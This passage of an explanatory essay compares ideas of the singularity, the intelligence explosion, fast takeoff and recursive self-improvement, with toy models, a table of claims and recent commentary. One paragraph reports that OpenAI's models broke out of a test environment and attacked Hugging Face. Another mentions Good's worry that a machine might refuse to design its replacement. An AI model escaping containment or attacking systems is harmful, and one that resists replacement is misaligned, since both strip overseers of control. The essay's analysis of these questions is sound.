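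Amplification can also end by itself. Burtsev considers a method of building AI that has a fixed limit, with progress getting harder as the limit approaches. He sets σ to 2/(1 − x), where x is 0 for today's systems and 1 at the limit. If the realised benefit of AI, χa, stays at 5, R starts at 2.5, falls to 1.25 halfway to the limit and drops below 1 after 0.6. He places human-level AI at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8, purely for illustration. In this example the explosion would carry AI past the human level but start to fade before superintelligence, unless someone found a new method with a higher limit. With different numbers it could fade earlier or later, possibly too late to matter, and Burtsev presents his scenarios as demonstrations, not forecasts.

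The most useful extension covers several companies at once. Suppose two companies each have an R of 0.7, too low to sustain an explosion alone. They also learn from each other through published papers, shared software and employees who change jobs, which adds 0.4 to each. Their combined R is 1.1, so improvements that would have died away inside either company grow as they pass between the two.

A study of one company could miss this, however good its access. The same point gives some support to McCandlish's reason for the redactions. If Anthropic's methods would help its competitors go faster, publishing them would raise the combined figure even if Anthropic's own stayed the same. But the redactions also prevent everyone else from working out the figure.

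## Which of these claims can be held without the others?

People can hold most of these claims separately. Someone can accept that AI has sped up Anthropic's research and still doubt that an intelligence explosion will follow, and someone who expects an explosion doesn't have to expect a quick one. Of the main ideas, only a software intelligence explosion strictly implies another, because it is by definition an intelligence explosion. A few of the others conflict, at least as their best-known advocates state them.

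### Three schools and their strong claims

In 2007 Yudkowsky complained that people were mashing different ideas into "Singularity paste". He separated three schools of thought and gave each a core claim and a strong claim:

- Accelerating change (Kurzweil). The core claim is that technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. The strong claim is that change follows smooth curves, usually exponential, which let us predict fairly precisely when AI will arrive.
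- The event horizon (Vinge). The core claim is that technology will soon improve on human intelligence and make the future different in kind. The strong claim is that only an equally smart mind could predict what a superhuman one will do, so the future after that point is absolutely unpredictable.
- The intelligence explosion (Good and Yudkowsky himself). The core claim is that minds smarter than ours could use their extra intelligence to become smarter still. The strong claim is that each improvement triggers more than one other of similar size, and the process reaches superintelligence before it meets physical limits.

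Yudkowsky thought that the core claims support each other, while the strong claims tend to contradict each other.

The core claims loosely support each other, but each could be true alone. If technology is accelerating, smarter-than-human minds should arrive sooner, and the claims of both other schools depend on such minds. However, a drug that made its users smarter than anyone now alive would bring about Vinge's strange future even if they never found a better drug. Machines could start designing better machines after a century of progress at a constant rate. Technology could also keep accelerating with people doing all the designing.

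Two of these claims are also in tension. If people have always used technology to build better technology, then AI that helps to build AI continues an old pattern, and it is less obvious that anything special happens once AI can build AI without people.

The strong claims conflict less than Yudkowsky suggests. His example is a forecaster who extends Moore's law to 2099, well past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. That forecast contradicts Vinge, who would say that nobody can predict that far ahead, and Good, whose machines would have outpaced the old trend. But a forecaster who extends the trend only until such AI arrives contradicts neither. Vinge himself used the hardware trend to predict a singularity between 2005 and 2030, and declined to say what would follow.

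Yudkowsky doesn't mention a third conflict, which is harder to avoid. His own strong claim predicts a rapid rise to superintelligence after smarter-than-human minds appear. If that period is absolutely unpredictable, as Vinge claims, nobody can justify this prediction. The two claims are compatible only if Vinge means that we can't predict the details of the future but may still be able to predict its general direction.

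Yudkowsky wanted each school to have premises and a conclusion as well as a definition. The Extropians, a group of technological optimists, had earlier defined the singularity as the time when technology develops fastest, just before it slows down. Yudkowsky rejected this definition because it did not include any claim about what would follow from reaching that point.

Thorstad applies a similar test, under which a singularity hypothesis must include a quantity, a claim that its growth will accelerate, and a claim that this growth will lead to a discontinuity in human history. Good's quantity is intelligence, Hanson's is economic output, and much of Kurzweil's case uses computing power per dollar. Evidence about one quantity may have little bearing on another. Nordhaus's tests of economic data, for example, are stronger evidence against a singularity in output than against one in intelligence.

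Some researchers then began to drop the assumptions that had come with the word "singularity", and later the word itself. In 2012, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argued that people should take an intelligence explosion seriously, and said they were not assuming that Moore's law would continue, that technology grows exponentially, or even that AI progress would speed up. Both worked at the Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky had co-founded and which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013 to avoid confusion with Singularity University, which Kurzweil had co-founded. Bostrom avoided "singularity" in his 2014 book because people had used it in so many senses.

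More precise terms have not solved the problem. Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collected definitions from Good onwards and found that other writers never adopted most of the terms. The few that spread include "singularity", "intelligence explosion" and "recursive self-improvement", and writers still disagree about what each means.

### What each idea requires

The table shows how five ideas relate to seven claims people often attach to them. "Required" means the idea depends on the claim, and "denied" means the idea's main advocate rejects it. "Fast takeoff" is used in Bostrom's sense, where AI goes from human level to superintelligence in days or less.

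| Claim | Good's explosion | Vinge's singularity | Kurzweil's singularity | Fast takeoff | Software explosion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines improve machines in a self-reinforcing loop | Required | Compatible | Compatible | Compatible | Required |
| Progress accelerates | Required | Compatible | Required | Compatible | Required |
| Human-level AI leads to superintelligence within months | Compatible | Compatible | Denied | Required | Compatible |
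| One project gets far ahead of the rest | Compatible | Compatible | Compatible | Compatible | Compatible |
| Nobody can foresee what follows | Compatible | Required | Denied | Compatible | Compatible |
| A long trend gives the date | Compatible | Compatible | Required | Compatible | Compatible |
| No new hardware is needed | Compatible | Compatible | Denied | Compatible | Required |

Every conflict in the table involves Kurzweil. He rejects Vinge's claim of unpredictability, he puts sixteen years between human-level AI and the singularity, and his forecast depends on computing power continuing to get cheaper. The other four ideas could all be true at once. Kurzweil's singularity is listed as "compatible" with the self-improvement loop because his definition doesn't include the loop, although his forecast for the 2030s and 2040s relies on some self-improvement.

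None of the five ideas requires one project to get far ahead of the others. But Yudkowsky defended both an intelligence explosion and the idea that one project would get far ahead in 2008, and people have tended to treat the two as one position since.

Two compatible claims may still affect each other's probability. Suppose someone gives an intelligence explosion a 50% chance, and a fast takeoff a 60% chance if there is an explosion and 10% if there isn't. Their overall chance of a fast takeoff is 35%. If they learn that no explosion is possible, that chance falls to 10%.

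### An explosion that takes decades

An intelligence explosion can be slow if its first rounds are long. Suppose the first machine that can design a better one takes two years to do it. Each new machine is 10% better than the last and takes 5% less time to design. Because the rounds keep getting shorter, this is an explosion from the start. But reaching a hundred times the original level takes 49 rounds, the last of which still lasts two months. The whole process takes about 37 years, which is a slow takeoff by Bostrom's measure.

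Good's argument doesn't rule out an explosion at this pace, though he might not have recognised it as one, since he imagined giant strides in medicine every month. A loop that includes mines, power stations and chip factories could easily begin this way. Hindustan Times similarly mentions the fear of a fast takeoff but adds that a self-improving AI would probably face speed limits at first. So the objection that factories take years to build counts against a fast takeoff and against a software explosion that has to wait for hardware, but much less against an explosion as such.

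### A fast takeoff with no loop

Finding a single missing idea can make a takeoff fast, as in Bostrom's example and in *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of Davidson's 2023 report. People could find this idea without help from machines, and then take thirty years to find the next one.

Machines this capable might well try to improve themselves at once, but if r were below 1, the world would have gone through a fast takeoff followed by slowing progress.

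*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* says Yudkowsky expected extra compute, along with the new abilities of AI systems, to bring superintelligence within a few hours to a few years, depending on where one starts counting. Because his forecast also relies on extra compute, evidence that AI contributes little to AI research would weaken but not refute it. The post also reports that Christiano, who argued for a gradual takeoff, still gave a fast one about a one-in-three chance.

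A takeoff can be alarming without being abrupt. Davidson predicted that a takeoff without any sudden jump would last about three years by his own measure, and that significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year.

### A steep curve with no threshold

Kurzweil's singularity needs a steep curve of progress, but no event has to start it. In one example from *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, an early coding assistant does 1% of the work of creating a new AI system. Later systems might do 2%, 5% and 50%, and a system that can do everything people do could, by definition, do all of it. If the share rose gradually, there would be no clear year in which machines began designing machines.

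However, a smooth curve does not by itself imply dramatic change. A post from CITP, a technology-policy centre at Princeton University, gives the example of a savings account that pays 1% interest. The balance grows exponentially but takes about 70 years to double, so its owner never suddenly becomes rich. Kurzweil's argument requires growth to be fast as well as exponential.

The post also denies that growth can become infinite and then treats exponential growth as the obvious alternative. But growth can be faster than exponential without ever reaching infinity, as Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Kurzweil's double exponential is one example. Ruling out a mathematical singularity therefore does not prove that progress will stop accelerating.

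We can also hold the threshold claim without the curve. Vinge's singularity begins when someone creates a mind greater than a human one, whether or not the previous century followed any trend. For example, a research team might create one by accident after decades of little progress.

### Superintelligence without an explosion

Human researchers could build superintelligence without any help from machines, because capability that rises by the same amount every year eventually passes any fixed level that physics allows. The economics writer Noah Smith takes roughly this view in his introduction to Naam's *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* (September 2026). He is agnostic about an intelligence explosion but expects the AI of 2040 to look godlike either way, so he doubts that the debate matters much in practice.

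Smith is right that steady progress could lead to superintelligence, but it still matters whether there is an explosion. Steady progress gives governments more time, and a government that has until 2040 can learn from its mistakes. It may also need more funding. If ideas keep getting harder to find and AI doesn't make up the difference, somebody has to pay for more researchers and chips each year, and progress slows when the money runs out. In a software explosion, AI systems supply the extra research themselves. A recession or a law could therefore interrupt steady progress more easily than an explosion.

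An argument that the self-improvement loop is too weak is therefore a reason to expect superintelligence later, not to think it impossible. Naam seems to accept this. He thinks the loop is several times too weak to sustain itself, but still expects extremely fast progress compared with almost any other technology.

### Rapid growth without better software

The world economy could grow explosively without any improvement in AI software. If a thousand robots could run every part of the supply chain, from mining to assembly, and together build another thousand in a year, their number would double annually. After ten years there would be about a million robots, all of the original design. The growth would continue until materials, energy or customers ran short. Cunningham quotes a similar conclusion from the economists Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek, who found that automating production alone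 would dramatically raise the growth rate, while automating research would speed up the change but might not produce it on its own.

Conversely, AI research could keep speeding itself up inside a few companies while the rest of the economy barely changed. The economist Charles Jones argues that growth accelerates only once machines can do the vast majority of the "weak links", the tasks that limit how much everything else can produce. A superhuman programmer doesn't make a hospital much more productive if patients still have to wait for a nurse.

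The two kinds of feedback could reinforce each other, though. In a 2026 paper, Davidson, Korinek and two colleagues distinguish technological loops, in which one invention makes the next easier, from an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more investment. Growth becomes explosive if the combined strength of these loops overcomes diminishing returns. A software loop too weak to accelerate alone could still make growth explosive if its products also helped pay for new chip factories. This connection matters when giving separate probabilities to the software explosion and to explosive growth.

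Economists also disagree about how much growth would count. Nordhaus says a singularity begins when the economy grows by more than 20% a year. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu define "explosive growth" as 30% a year, as Davidson did earlier. At 20% a year, output doubles in 3.8 years, which is just fast enough to satisfy Christiano's test for a slow takeoff. An economy could therefore meet Nordhaus's definition of a singularity and Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff in the same four years.

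### Who holds which combination now

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, combines parts of all three schools. He wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025) that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started". The event horizon is Vinge's image, but Altman doesn't accept Vinge's conclusion that the future beyond it is unpredictable, because he forecasts systems that reach novel insights in 2026 and robots that work in the physical world in 2027. He also expects people in the 2030s to love their families and swim in lakes much as they do now. Like Kurzweil, he sees progress as a curve, "one smooth curve" in his words, that always looks vertical ahead and flat behind.

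Altman also describes a modest loop. He calls researchers' use of AI to build better AI "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" and says it isn't the same as a system updating its own code autonomously. The acceleration he expects doesn't rely on software alone, because he includes physical loops, such as robots that build other robots and data centres that help to build more data centres.

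*Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that by July 2026 Altman was saying "we are now, like, in the singularity". Elon Musk posted much the same thing after OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Brian Jackson, an analyst interviewed for the article, objected that the models had been pursuing a task people gave them and that OpenAI could still shut them down. He thinks a singularity would also require AI that sets its own goals and sustains itself. This test is stricter than Altman's and close to Vinge's view that an ultraintelligent machine would not be anyone's tool.

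Altman's version is hard to test. If wonders arrive one at a time and soon become routine, any new ability can count as a sign of the singularity, and a year without one does not count against it. Good's claim could more easily be proved wrong because it predicts a feedback loop that researchers can look for.

Erdil, Besiroglu and Matthew Barnett, who founded the start-up Mechanize, take explosive economic growth seriously but put less weight on automated AI research. The title of Erdil and Barnett's 2025 article, *Most AI Value Will Come from Broad Automation, Not from R&D*, summarizes this position. They doubt that a "software-only singularity", their name for a software explosion, would get far. Their position is consistent, because robots and AI workers can multiply output without first becoming superhuman researchers. Erdil still gives a 20% chance of an explosion before 2029, which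 suggests that he doesn't treat the software route as negligible.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject more of the claims. They allow that AI methods may improve quickly, but expect the economic transformation to take decades because businesses and institutions adopt new technology slowly. Slow adoption is a strong reason to doubt that economic output will soon double in a single year, but a weaker reason to doubt a software explosion, since an AI company can use a new model in its own research as soon as training ends.

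By contrast, *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and his co-authors, combines an accelerating feedback loop, a transition to superintelligence within months, and a leading project whose advantage matters greatly. Refuting any one of these claims would show that the scenario is wrong, but a critic who wanted to show that there is nothing to worry about would have to address each claim separately.

### Weak and strong recursion

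Writers now use "recursive self-improvement" about as loosely as they once used "singularity". Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) begins with Good's intelligence explosion, then says that this recursive self-improvement "may already be underway" because AI has helped to design AI for years. That evidence supports the claim that AI contributes to AI development, but not Good's claim of an intelligence explosion.

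The same thing happens when people explain the older terms. An article from the University of Sydney, arguing that Altman was wrong, says that "singularity" has a precise meaning and credits Vinge with defining it as the point when a machine surpasses people and keeps improving itself. This definition adds Good's self-improvement loop to Vinge's event, which could also come about through biology. Quiroz-Gutierrez describes Kurzweil's singularity as an unmistakable break after which nobody can predict technological progress, which is closer to Vinge's singularity than to Kurzweil's.

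Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, distinguishes weak from strong recursion in *Iron Makes Iron* (2026). In weak recursion, a technology is a key input to more and better versions of itself. For example, ironworkers used iron tools to make more iron, and railways carried the rails for new railways. In strong recursion, a technology autonomously plans and carries out the development of its successor. Ball thinks this has never happened, even among people, who pass on knowledge to their children but don't design better brains for them.

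Ball concludes that METR found ample evidence of weak recursion and almost none of strong recursion, because people still seem to set the tasks on which the models improved. This fits METR's finding that AI mostly assists Anthropic's researchers. He also observes that METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but that companies have enormously expanded the computing power they use to run models. This doesn't contradict METR, since running more AI assistants is one way AI speeds up research. But if running them required extra chips, the speed-up is weaker evidence for a software explosion.

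Jack Clark of Anthropic had made almost the same distinction in June, when he contrasted a "prosaic" version, a compounding speed-up in the productivity of AI companies, with a "maximalist" one, in which a system designs its own successor. Writers still use different labels for similar ideas. *What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?* uses "easy" for self-improvement in which AI systems replace human researchers and develop other, better AI, which is nearly the same as what Ball calls "strong". The post's "hard" kind is an AI system that rebuilds itself and keeps exactly the same memories and goals.

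Lermen says in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly* that this last sense is close to the original one. In 2008 Yudkowsky used the term to mean a system that rewrites the algorithm it is running on. An AI system that improves itself keeps its aims, while one that trains a successor may be replaced by a system with different aims. Good's worry that a selfish machine might refuse to design its replacement therefore applies only to the second case.

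Ball has changed his own use of "recursive self-improvement" too. In FAI's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (February 2026), he used it to mean AI companies automating large parts of their research and expanding their effective workforces to hundreds of thousands. By November, he was warning people not to conclude that recursive self-improvement is happening when the recursion is only weak.

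Woodhouse wrote in *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming* that Anthropic had largely met its own definition of recursive self-improvement by acknowledging that its pace might have doubled. But the Anthropic Institute's published definition requires a system that can design and develop its successor fully autonomously, and the institute said in June that nobody had reached that point. A doubled pace is relevant to a different standard, the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in the company's safety policy. The Indian Express used the fully autonomous sense in its report on the METR study.

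Ball's distinction is useful for deciding who controls the research but not for predicting whether progress will run away, because strong recursion could be slow. Ajeya Cotra of METR distinguishes three points in the automation of an activity. At "adequacy", machines can just barely keep the activity going with no people at all. At "parity", removing the machines would slow it more than removing the people. At "supremacy", removing the people would speed it up. AI research at adequacy would be strongly recursive in Ball's sense but might still advance far more slowly than it does with people involved.

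Weak recursion could be explosive. Suppose managers at an AI company approve every project, but each year's models let the staff work 50% faster than the year before, even after allowing for harder problems. After five years, research would be more than seven times as fast. Ball would call this weak recursion as long as the managers' approval was more than a formality. He accepts that weak recursion could soon bring faster gains than anyone has yet seen, so he supports outside evaluators and audits. But he opposes a ban on using AI to improve AI.
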